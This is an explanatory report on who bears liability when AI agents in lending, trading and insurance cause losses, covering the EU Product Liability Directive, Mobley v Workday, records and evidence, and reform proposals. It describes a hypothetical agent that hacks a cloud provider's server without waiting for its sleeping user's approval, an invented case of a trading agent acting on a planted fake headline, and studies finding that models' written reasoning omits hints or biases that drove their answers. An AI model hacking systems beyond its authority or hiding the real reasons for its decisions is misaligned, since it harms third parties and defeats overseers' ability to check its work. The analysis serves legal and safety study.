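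Judges worry that liability for lost money has no natural limit. A physical accident injures the people near it, but one wrong statement or faulty program can cost anyone who uses it money. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Judges also expect businesses to protect themselves by contract, and a negligence claim could upset the bargain they struck.

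The main exception applies when the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy. The bank gave a favourable reference, the customer failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives such information can owe a duty of care, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Vendors' disclaimers can protect them in much the same way.

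Countries differ on whether tort law compensates pure economic loss. Most American states have some version of the economic loss rule, which restricts such claims. German law generally allows compensation only in special cases, such as breach of a protective statute, while French law has no general bar. Singapore applies one test to every kind of loss, set out in *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). The claimant in that case, a building contractor, still lost its claim that the certifier had undervalued its work. It could pursue the money under its contract with the building's owner.

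The borrowers are in a similar position, since they can complain to the lender. The homeowner with the leaking pipe is too, since she can sue her insurer. The fear of unlimited claims is convincing for a model developer with hundreds of millions of users, but much less so for a vendor that built an agent for one lender and knows exactly whose applications the agent will decide.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

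Under *product liability*, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* expressly extends this liability to software. It covers products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

The Directive suits AI agents well in most respects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company rebuts it. Claimants can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, and no contract can limit their rights. A company also counts as a manufacturer if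 it develops software for its own use or sells another company's software under its own name.

But the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) compensates individuals only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble confirms that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand must pay for harm to people but not for lost money.

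Most losses in finance therefore fall outside it, with a few possible exceptions.

| What happened | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| An insurer's agent wrongly refuses a €4,000 claim for a leaking pipe | No. The loss is purely financial |
| An adviser's agent loses a client's savings on bad investments | No, for the same reason |
| A bank has to compensate customers for its agent's errors | No. Only individuals can be the injured person |
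| A budgeting agent deletes a household's only copy of its records | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| An agent corrupts the key to a consumer's cryptocurrency wallet | Arguable. The Directive covers material losses that result from destroyed data, which might include the coins |
| A health insurer's agent wrongly stops a patient's care and she gets worse | Arguable. Injury counts, but she must show that the software was unsafe and caused it |

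Under the Directive, a company also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that matters for unpredictable software. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law, and five countries had made no known progress. Until a country enacts the Directive, an injured person there generally can't enforce it against a private company.

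The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. It left each country to decide which losses could be compensated, so a German borrower's claim for lost money would still have faced the same obstacles. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers had split over reviving such rules.

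### The vendor as its client's agent

An American hiring case offers another way to hold a vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the theory that a vendor that does part of an employer's hiring can itself be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The federal statutes on discrimination at work define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory at an early stage of the case against Workday. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on the software's unequal effects. She reasoned that, on the facts alleged,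 Workday was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

Chang argues that a vendor's liability should depend on how much its output influences the decision. A vendor would count as an agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never did, while a company that only publishes a model for others to run would not. The CJEU used similar reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores.

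Agency law also requires the principal to control the agent, which is hard to establish when the employer cannot see how the software decides. Chang replies that the employer keeps a right of control because it can override results, reconfigure the software or end the contract. That is probably enough for agency, although an employer that has not been told how the software works can hardly use the right well. He is less convincing when he treats the agreement of the judge, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as independent support, because the lawyers would have adopted a theory that had already won in any case.

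The case grew in May 2025, when Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claims and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

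In July, while the parties were still exchanging evidence, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a June ruling that Workday may withhold its bias-testing data as legally privileged. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was in fact an agent. The company told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

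The theory would not transfer automatically to finance because it rests on the words "any agent". For lenders, Regulation B may be an even better basis, because it defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which comes close to Lin's description of Workday. An applicant could argue that a vendor whose agent refuses loans is itself a creditor. The vendor would answer that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act refers to those who extend or arrange credit, and that a regulation cannot go further than the statute. The vendor would also dispute whether the Act allows claims based on unequal effects.

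Claims against vendors are less promising in insurance. The insurer owes the duty to handle claims in good faith, and state statutes on unfair claims practices also apply mainly to insurers. In *Sanchez v Lindsey Morden Claims Services* (1999), a California appeal court held that an outside claims adjuster hired by an insurer owed the policyholder no duty of care, and a software vendor could rely on that decision. A patient alleging discrimination would have a better chance if the statute she sued under covered agents or others who take part in the decision.

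### When a technology company needs authorisation

A vendor can also become responsible by doing something that only a licensed firm may do. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, by way of business, without authorisation or an exemption. Regulated activities include advising on investments, arranging deals in them and managing them. The ban depends on what the company does, which is why the FCA has warned technology providers.

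A vendor that supplies an agent to a bank usually needs no authorisation, because the bank makes the loans or gives the advice. The position changes when a company offers the agent to the public:

- If the agent explains what an index fund is, it gives information, which is generally unregulated.
- If it tells a user to buy a particular fund, the company is probably advising on investments.
- If it chooses and buys funds for her at its own discretion, the company is probably managing investments.
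- If it starts payments from her bank account, the company may need a separate licence under the payment rules.

The test for investment advice is stricter for unlicensed companies than for most authorised firms. An authorised firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but an unlicensed company can also be giving regulated advice when it offers a less personal opinion on the merits of a particular investment. Recommending an ordinary savings account is not regulated advice.

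US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court exempted publishers of impersonal newsletters. That exemption is unlikely to cover an agent that bases its advice on a subscriber's age, debts and pension. EU law requires authorisation for personal recommendations on investments.

General-purpose chatbots are the difficult case because users ask them for financial advice even though their makers may not intend them to give it. Mills found that roughly a quarter of consumers trust such tools for financial guidance, but few know that they would have no formal route to redress. He called on the FCA to study how these models, which are outside its jurisdiction, influence consumers.

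In the UK, a company that operates without authorisation commits a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. Its customer also gets an unusually strong claim. She can refuse to perform an agreement the company made in the course of the unauthorised activity, recover what she paid under it, and claim compensation for losses from parting with the money. A court can still enforce the agreement if that is just and equitable. The rule against recovering pure economic loss doesn't apply to this claim, and she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the claim helps only customers who dealt with the company themselves.

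### What insurers exclude and cover

If a small vendor cannot afford to pay compensation, recovery depends largely on its insurance. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage. Financial losses usually fall under professional indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions insurance. Many of these policies were written before agents existed and do not mention AI. The vendor will argue that a wrongful decision by its agent is a professional error. Its insurer may reply that the policy covers mistakes by staff, not software.

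Some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related claims from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include professional liability. An exclusion for any use of AI could remove coverage for far more than agents' errors, because an employee may have used AI somewhere in almost any piece of work.

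Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover requires a measurement of the tool's initial performance. If a lending agent misread irregular incomes from its first day, the insurer could argue that the agent's performance never fell.

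Insurers are cautious partly because agents' errors may not be independent of one another. An insurer can cover one loan officer's carelessness because the other loan officers are probably being careful. But if a thousand lenders run agents on the same model and an update makes it misread payslips, they may all claim in the same week. FCA rules also forbid firms to insure themselves against FCA fines, so insurance won't cover all their losses.

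## Proving what an agent did and why

An insurer will want proof that a lending agent made an error before paying for it, and courts and regulators will want the same proof before assigning blame. How much proof they need depends on the claim. The homeowner with the leaking pipe can win a claim under her policy without knowing anything about the software. But claims of negligence or fraud, and cases against senior managers, depend on which safeguard failed and what people knew at the time, so somebody has to reconstruct a single decision from records.

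### What a complete record contains

A reviewer who wants to reconstruct a decision needs:

- **inputs:** the data the agent read, with its source and arrival time, and anything the agent drew from its own memory;
- **instructions** from the developer, the deployer and the user;
- **the model version** and its settings;
- **tool calls:** what the agent sent to each tool and what came back;
- **permissions** in force at that moment;
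- **approvals:** who approved or overrode the action, and what that person saw; and
- **the outcome**, preferably confirmed by an outsider such as a broker.

Few systems keep all the records needed to prove what an agent did and why. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists five elements that a record should contain at minimum: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version, and human intervention. No study it reviewed recorded more than three. Those were research systems, so a regulated firm may keep fuller records.

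Cryptographic signatures can reveal whether somebody altered a log entry, but *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an unaltered entry can still be false. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result that a log written only by the audited party cannot show that it is complete. A second, independent log helps with both problems. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a firm's mail system records that an agent emailed a document, but the separate permissions system has no permission covering the email. This mismatch might have gone unnoticed if the agent had kept the only log.

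### One trade, from log to judgment

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* follows an invented trade in shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

1. **Day 1:** An altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches a trading agent's news feed. The agent stores the belief that NVIDIA's outlook is positive.
2. **Day 3:** The agent buys 2,000 shares. Its stated reason is "upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence.
3. **Day 5:** It orders 1,000 more. The order passes a check against a 3,000-share limit, and the head of the desk approves it. The broker fills only 800, but the agent's own book shows all 1,000.
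4. **Day 9:** A loss starts a review.

Suppose the agent was managing a pension fund's money, nobody had reviewed the Day 3 purchase, and the fund sues the investment manager. By the agent's own account, the purchase was an ordinary judgment that turned out badly, which is not negligence. The fund's case improves if it checks the news supplier's archive and finds that the supplier never published the headline, because it can then argue that a careful manager would have made the agent confirm such news with a second source.

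The agent's memory shows that both purchases relied on the headline and that a bond trade on Day 4 did not. The broker's records show that the fund holds 2,800 shares, so a claim that the manager exceeded the 3,000-share limit would fail. If the court accepts the fund's argument about care, it can award the loss on those shares and leave out the bond trade. The desk head's approval is a weak defence for the second purchase unless he could see where the agent's belief came from.

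| Missing record | What nobody can then show | What fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The headline, its source and arrival time | That the agent acted on false news | The fund's negligence claim |
| The agent's memory | That the Day 5 order relied on the headline | The claim for the second purchase |
| Instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to trade on unconfirmed news | An allegation of recklessness or fraud |
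| Model version | Whether the vendor had changed the model since the manager tested it | The manager's claim against the vendor |
| Tool calls | Whether the agent looked for a second source | The manager's defence that it did |
| Permissions | Which limit applied that day | The manager's defence that the order was within its authority |
| Approval, and what the approver saw | What the desk head knew | A regulator's case against him |
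| Broker's confirmation | How many shares the fund owns | The calculation of damages |

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can support a legal finding only if it captures the relationship the finding depends on. For example, an entry reading "approved" is not enough unless it shows who approved which order.

A gap in the records usually hurts the party with the burden of proof. The fund has to prove negligence, but the manager holds most of the records, so poor recordkeeping can protect the manager unless the law corrects for it.

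### Why a rerun may give a different answer

One way to fill a gap in the evidence is to run the agent again on the same inputs. This usually works with conventional software, but a language model can produce different output each time. It generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from the likely candidates, and one different token can change everything after it. The vendor may also have updated the model since the disputed decision, the agent's memory may have changed, and a live price feed will return today's prices.

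Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of financial agents on invented cases. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision every time on 84% of the problems, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. When given a negative trade price, it quarantined the record in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a person only in the first. A rerun would therefore be little help in a dispute about whether the agent had alerted anyone.

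A few reruns can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all give the same answer. With eight runs, the chance falls to about 43%.

Firms can reduce the variation between runs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of tokens. It also cites a system that repeated its output exactly on fixed hardware. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports complete consistency with the randomness setting at zero, though larger models were less consistent. A firm that rents its model from a vendor may not control the hardware or be able to retrieve the old version. Even an exact rerun needs the original inputs, so it cannot replace the log.

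### Stated reasons and real causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like testimony. In IMDA's hypothetical case, Alice's agent wrote that it ought to ask her before hacking the server but that she was asleep. If this was the real reason, a better instruction from Alice would probably have made no difference, which would help her if the victims sued. The group questioned whether a court could rely on the agent's written reasoning.

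Researchers test such reasoning by asking a model a question with and without a hint about the answer, then examining the cases where the hint changed its answer. Faithful reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer, so in these cases it should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The share of changed answers in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. In an earlier test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, acknowledged the hint's influence in 0% to 59% of its changed answers, depending on the type of hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length, never exceeded 7%.

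Young also searched the text for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. A firm that saves only the final answers may be discarding its best evidence.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated reasons for a lending decision can omit a factor that influenced it. The researchers gave seven models pairs of invented loan applications that differed in one respect. When they varied a single sentence about religion across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 loans. Yet it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's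 creditworthiness in the other.

According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary on Regulation B forbids lenders from leaving out any principal reason for a refusal, so an American lender that copied this reasoning into its notice could break the law.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, but a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. The reasoning behind a long affordability calculation may therefore be better evidence than the reasoning behind a quick judgment about a borrower's character. But written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra is substantially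 better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and at controlling what it writes.

IMDA suggests that courts may need more reliable methods, such as examining a model's internal workings. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that do this, and none helped an AI investigator predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt.

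The researchers got clearer answers by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2 in computing. An expert could do the same with the nurse's loan application, removing a missed payment and comparing the refusal rates. This would show what influences the model in general, but only for the version the expert can obtain, and it would not prove what caused the refusal in dispute.

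### What firms must record

US brokers must keep records whether or not anyone sues them. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a record of each customer order, including its terms and timing. Rule 17a-4 requires electronic records to be kept either on storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can recreate anything altered or deleted. Brokers must keep business communications for three years, while investment advisers must keep them for five. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers*, by the industry body SIFMA, calls for removing this difference.

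These duties also cover what an agent tells a customer. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, notes that FINRA's retention requirements apply to AI-generated content, including chatbot messages. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* finds that the rules do not settle whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning.

FINRA has offered suggestions on proving what an agent did, though Ruppert's article on agents states that it creates no new requirements. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's advice on prompt and output logs as much more specific than the previous year's. The next report came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says it warns that "limited auditability" may compound agents' risks, and that it suggests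 keeping detailed activity logs and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems.

Firms can face large penalties just for failing to keep records. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total because staff had discussed business in private messages that the firms did not keep. The SEC did not have to show that any message concealed a bad trade.

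EU firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. High-frequency traders must also record every order in sequence, including cancellations. A transaction report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and firms must record who made and approved each material change to their trading software. The UK inherited these rules after Brexit. The required records would show which agent bought the NVIDIA shares but not why. If the vendor updated the model without telling the firm, the firm's change records could omit the update.

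The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring what a reviewer needs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Once the postponed duties apply, they will cover the nurse's loan but not the NVIDIA trade, because algorithmic trading is not on the Act's high-risk list. The six-month minimum is also much shorter than the six years an English claimant generally has to sue for breach of contract.

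No regulator prescribes a format for agents' logs. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two drafts from November 2026 that propose common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

### When the other side has the evidence

A claimant usually has to get the records from her opponent. American discovery is the broadest route because a party can demand anything relevant to a claim and proportionate to the case, as in the case against UnitedHealth. English courts also order disclosure, sometimes before a claim begins, but often limit it to particular issues. Courts in much of continental Europe expect the claimant to identify the documents she wants, which is difficult if she doesn't know how the agent works.

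Trade secrecy rarely keeps relevant evidence out of a case entirely. A judge can allow only the lawyers and experts to see the material, or inspect it privately. Cost is often the bigger obstacle, since a customer disputing a $900 payment cannot hire an expert to test a language model.

In US federal courts, the party that calls an expert must show that the expert more likely than not used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Methods for judging an agent's reasoning are open to dispute. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so two competent experts could reach different conclusions from the same log.

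Courts can also trust software too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, in cases that relied on the Horizon accounting system. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which the defendants had little means of finding. The claimants in a later civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, obtained a log of known errors that the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

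If a firm has no records, a court may draw an *adverse inference*, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the firm. In the old English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a jeweller refused to return a stone that a chimney sweep's boy had found, and the judge told the jury to assume that it was the finest stone that would fit the setting.

Modern American rules are more cautious about electronic records. Under Federal Rule 37(e), if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve data once it should expect a lawsuit, and the lost data cannot be restored or replaced, a court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. But it can presume that the data was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. An investment manager whose system automatically deletes prompts after 30 days would often escape that presumption, unless it deliberately left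 the deletion running after the pension fund complained.

The rule does not help if the firm never created the record, but English law can. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships, and a former crew member's estate claimed for his hearing loss. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty makes evidence unavailable, a court may view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A bank that breaches a duty to log its agent's decisions could face the same treatment. The argument is much weaker if no rule required the log, so private claims, as well as regulatory ones, can depend on the scope of recordkeeping duties.

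The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further by requiring courts to presume that a product was defective if the claimant presents a plausible case and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The company can rebut that presumption. But the Directive does not cover the pension fund's purely financial loss.

A firm that logs only what the rules require takes a risk, because it may later need fuller records to show a regulator that it took care, or to prove that its vendor caused a loss.

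## Proposals to change who bears responsibility

Better records would help victims prove who was careless, but they would not help when nobody was careless. Some reformers want victims to be compensated in those cases. Others want to make careless firms easier to sue, or to ensure that victims can find someone able to pay.

Many people who have studied the question would change little. According to Kirk and colleagues, the Mills Review drew on 140 written submissions, and no respondent wanted to change the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime. The Review describes the UK's existing principles as a credible foundation. A majority of IMDA's working group likewise thought that the common law could handle many cases, though at considerable cost to claimants.

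This view is convincing for disputes between a regulated firm and its customers. The homeowner with the leaking pipe can already sue on her policy or go to the ombudsman. It is less convincing for people who have no contract with the firm, because they often cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Economists who study accident law often recommend putting liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain how this favours strict liability for the company that provides an agent. A user may not be able to tell whether the agent is defective, and probably could not repair a defect if she found one.

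The provider, however, cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with the agent, and may not want a risk it cannot measure. Gabison and Xian therefore draw on the economist Ronald Coase to argue that once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable, the companies can use contracts to move the risk to whoever can handle it best.

Coase's solution requires parties who can bargain with each other. A lender can negotiate with its vendor, although the vendor's standard cap on liability may leave little to negotiate. Third parties harmed by the agent have no chance to negotiate, so the law's default rule matters most to them.

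Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes deciding who should pay by how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. He would look at who had the safety test results, who could alter the agent, and who had money. He prefers this approach to asking who was to blame, because companies could answer that question by pointing to the agent's autonomy. He also warns that if liability depended on how much control a company exercised, companies could escape it by exercising less.

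In finance, control over the agent and ability to pay are usually both reasons to make the deployer pay. A lender decides which loans its agent may approve, can switch it off, and must hold capital. But a start-up may have complete control of its agent and almost no money. Also, if a model update makes a thousand lenders' agents misread payslips, the developer can correct the error once, while each lender would have to discover it separately.

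### Strict liability for deployers

A strict liability rule would make a firm that runs an agent pay for the harm the agent causes, even if nobody proves that the firm was careless. IMDA's group compared strict liability with negligence using the example of Alice's agent, which hacked a cloud provider to get her details and exposed other customers' files. If the extra downtime costs the cloud provider $400,000 and identity thieves take $1,500 from each of 200 customers, the total loss is $700,000.

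Legislators would first have to define "deployer". The group briefly considered treating Alice as one because she set the agent's goal and limits. She would then owe $700,000, although she only wanted to book a class. The group decided to treat her as a user, so the natural defendant is Company Y, which built the assistant and supplied it to her.

| | Negligence | Strict liability for Company Y |
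|---|---|---|
| What the victims must prove | A duty of care, carelessness, causation, a foreseeable type of loss, and the amount | That the agent caused the loss, and the amount |
| Company Y was careless | It pays if the victims can prove all of this | It pays |
| Everyone was careful | The victims bear the $700,000 | Company Y pays |
| The cloud provider had poor security | It recovers less, and may owe its customers money | The same, if the law keeps a reduction for the victim's own carelessness |
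| What good testing does for Company Y | It may defeat the claim | It reduces the number of claims but is no defence |

The group accepted that everyone might have been careful, including the cloud provider, which had industry-standard security. Even if Company Y had been careless, a court could still find the losses too remote. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents that behave so unpredictably.

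Company Y's terms make users responsible for whatever the agent does. The terms don't bind the victims, but Company Y might pay the victims and then use the terms to recover the money from Alice. A strict liability statute would have to bar that recovery.

Some members objected that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing and guardrails the same as one that did not. Both are liable for the harm their agents cause, but the company that invested pays less in damages because its agents cause less harm. Suppose an agent would cause outsiders $300,000 of harm a year, and a control costing $100,000 a year would reduce that to $60,000. Under strict liability, the company buys the control because its total cost falls from $300,000 to $160,000. Under negligence, it also buys the control, because a court that knew these figures would find it careless not to, but outsiders bear the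 remaining $60,000 of harm.

The two rules can still lead to different decisions about whether to use the agent at all. If the agent earns the company $140,000 a year before these costs, the company makes $40,000 under negligence and keeps running it. Under strict liability it loses $20,000, so it improves or withdraws the agent. Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence law encourages people to take care, but only strict liability also makes them consider whether the activity is worth its remaining harm.

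A more serious objection is that liability might have no limit. Under an unrestricted rule, anyone who sold shares while Citigroup's mistaken orders were pushing prices down could claim compensation. IMDA's group discussed restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. If one hop means the party whose system the agent attacked, the cloud provider would recover its $400,000 but the 200 customers would get nothing. A cap would be fairer, provided individuals were paid before companies.

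The European Parliament asked for a similar rule in October 2020, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and a cap of €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The Commission instead proposed a fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned. The Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss.

Since 2025, the rules of India's securities regulator, SEBI, have made the firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. The rules establish who answers to the regulator, but they do not by themselves give third parties a claim for damages.

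### Paying the victim first

A *pay-first rule* requires one company to compensate the victim promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim avoids a long technical dispute over whether the model, the tool or the assistant failed. IMDA's group suggested choosing the company based on its financial strength or its closeness to the events.

Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates a person injured by an automated vehicle that was driving itself, and can then claim from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. Banks already do much the same when they refund an unauthorised payment and pursue the company that initiated it.

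A company that compensates people harmed by its agent may be unable to recover the money from the agent's vendor. If a lender pays £1 million in compensation and its contract caps the vendor's liability at £120,000, the lender bears at least £880,000 even if the vendor caused the whole loss. Legislators could override the cap for these claims, which would raise the vendor's prices but also give the vendor a reason to improve the agent.

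Regulators could also fix each company's share of a loss in advance, as UK regulators did when they split the cost of payment scams equally between the sending and receiving firms. Fixed shares are quick to apply, but they make careful companies subsidise careless ones. A reasonable compromise would be to use fixed shares for small claims and let companies argue about blame when the sum justifies the cost of a dispute.

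### A presumption of fault without records

A court could presume that a firm was careless unless the firm produces adequate records of what its agent did. This would remove the advantage that poor recordkeeping now gives defendants. The claim by the pension fund that lost money on NVIDIA shares would no longer fail merely because the fund's manager had not stored the false headline.

Under the proposal, a careful firm with good records would pay little beyond the cost of storing them. A firm without records would have to prove its care in some other way or pay. The presumption would not help Alice's victims if Company Y's complete records showed that the company had been careful.

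Firms could respond by storing everything, including customers' private data, and giving claimants more logs than they can review. Regulators could address this by listing the records that count and limiting how long firms keep them. The vendor may also hold records that the deployer cannot get. This is a reason to keep the presumption, because a deployer can refuse to buy an agent whose vendor will not share its logs, while a claimant has no say in the purchase.

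The proposed AI Liability Directive contained a version of this rule. A court could have presumed a breach of duty if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. IMDA lists presumptions and recordkeeping requirements only as subjects for further study. Of the proposals to help claimants, this rule would change existing law least, because the English decision in *Keefe* on missing evidence already gives claimants some of the same help.

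### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A liability rule that favours victims does not help them if the defendant cannot pay, and it may push the development of AI agents towards companies with few assets. Kolt describes this danger in agency law's standard of care, which is higher for agents with special skills. If courts applied the standard to AI, companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents and leave the market to companies with fewer resources, whose agents could be less safe. Strict liability could have the same effect.

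Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money is available to compensate people harmed by an agent's decisions. Deployers or vendors would pay the premiums and pass much of the cost on to customers. Insurers could also encourage safety by charging less for well-tested agents, as motor insurers do for careful drivers.

Legislators cannot easily require firms to buy insurance that insurers don't want to sell, and some insurers already exclude AI from their policies. If every lender needed a policy, a few insurers would in effect decide which agents could operate. A compensation fund avoids this by collecting a levy from the whole industry, but a flat levy makes careful firms pay for losses caused by careless ones.

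Compulsory insurance could cover losses up to a modest limit, with a compensation fund for losses above it. Both exist in finance already, though not specifically for AI. British and EU rules require companies that initiate payments to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. The UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays eligible customers when an authorised firm fails, but it does not protect every third party whom the firm's software agent might harm.

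The European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in a 2020 resolution. The Commission left the idea to a future review of its proposed AI Liability Directive, so it was dropped when the directive was withdrawn.

### A named person for AI

A senior manager role for AI would give regulators one person to question when an agent fails and nobody admits to having been in charge. That person would risk a fine or a ban and would probably expect higher pay. The role could also weaken the responsibility of the heads of lending and claims for their own agents, and UK regulators have already rejected the idea.

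A firm can instead name someone responsible for each system. The June 2026 draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) calls for firms to keep an inventory that identifies the owner, developer, validator and approver of every model. A board committee must approve high-risk models. But the owner can be an "individual or function", so a firm could name a department. If the owner had to be a person who reports to an existing senior manager, such as the head of lending, that manager would know whom to ask about the agent and would still answer for its loans.

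### Registering and identifying agents

Naming a manager is useful only if a victim or regulator knows which firm to ask. They may be unable to identify the firm if an agent trades cryptocurrency from an anonymous account. Kolt discusses a proposal for *agent identifiers*, which would show that an AI agent took part in an activity, together with real-time monitoring and logs.

Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a registration system for agents, modelled on company law. Registration would create a new kind of legal object, with requirements that depend on the risk. Limited liability would give people a reason to register, but courts could still hold the people behind an agent liable in some circumstances (*piercing the veil*).

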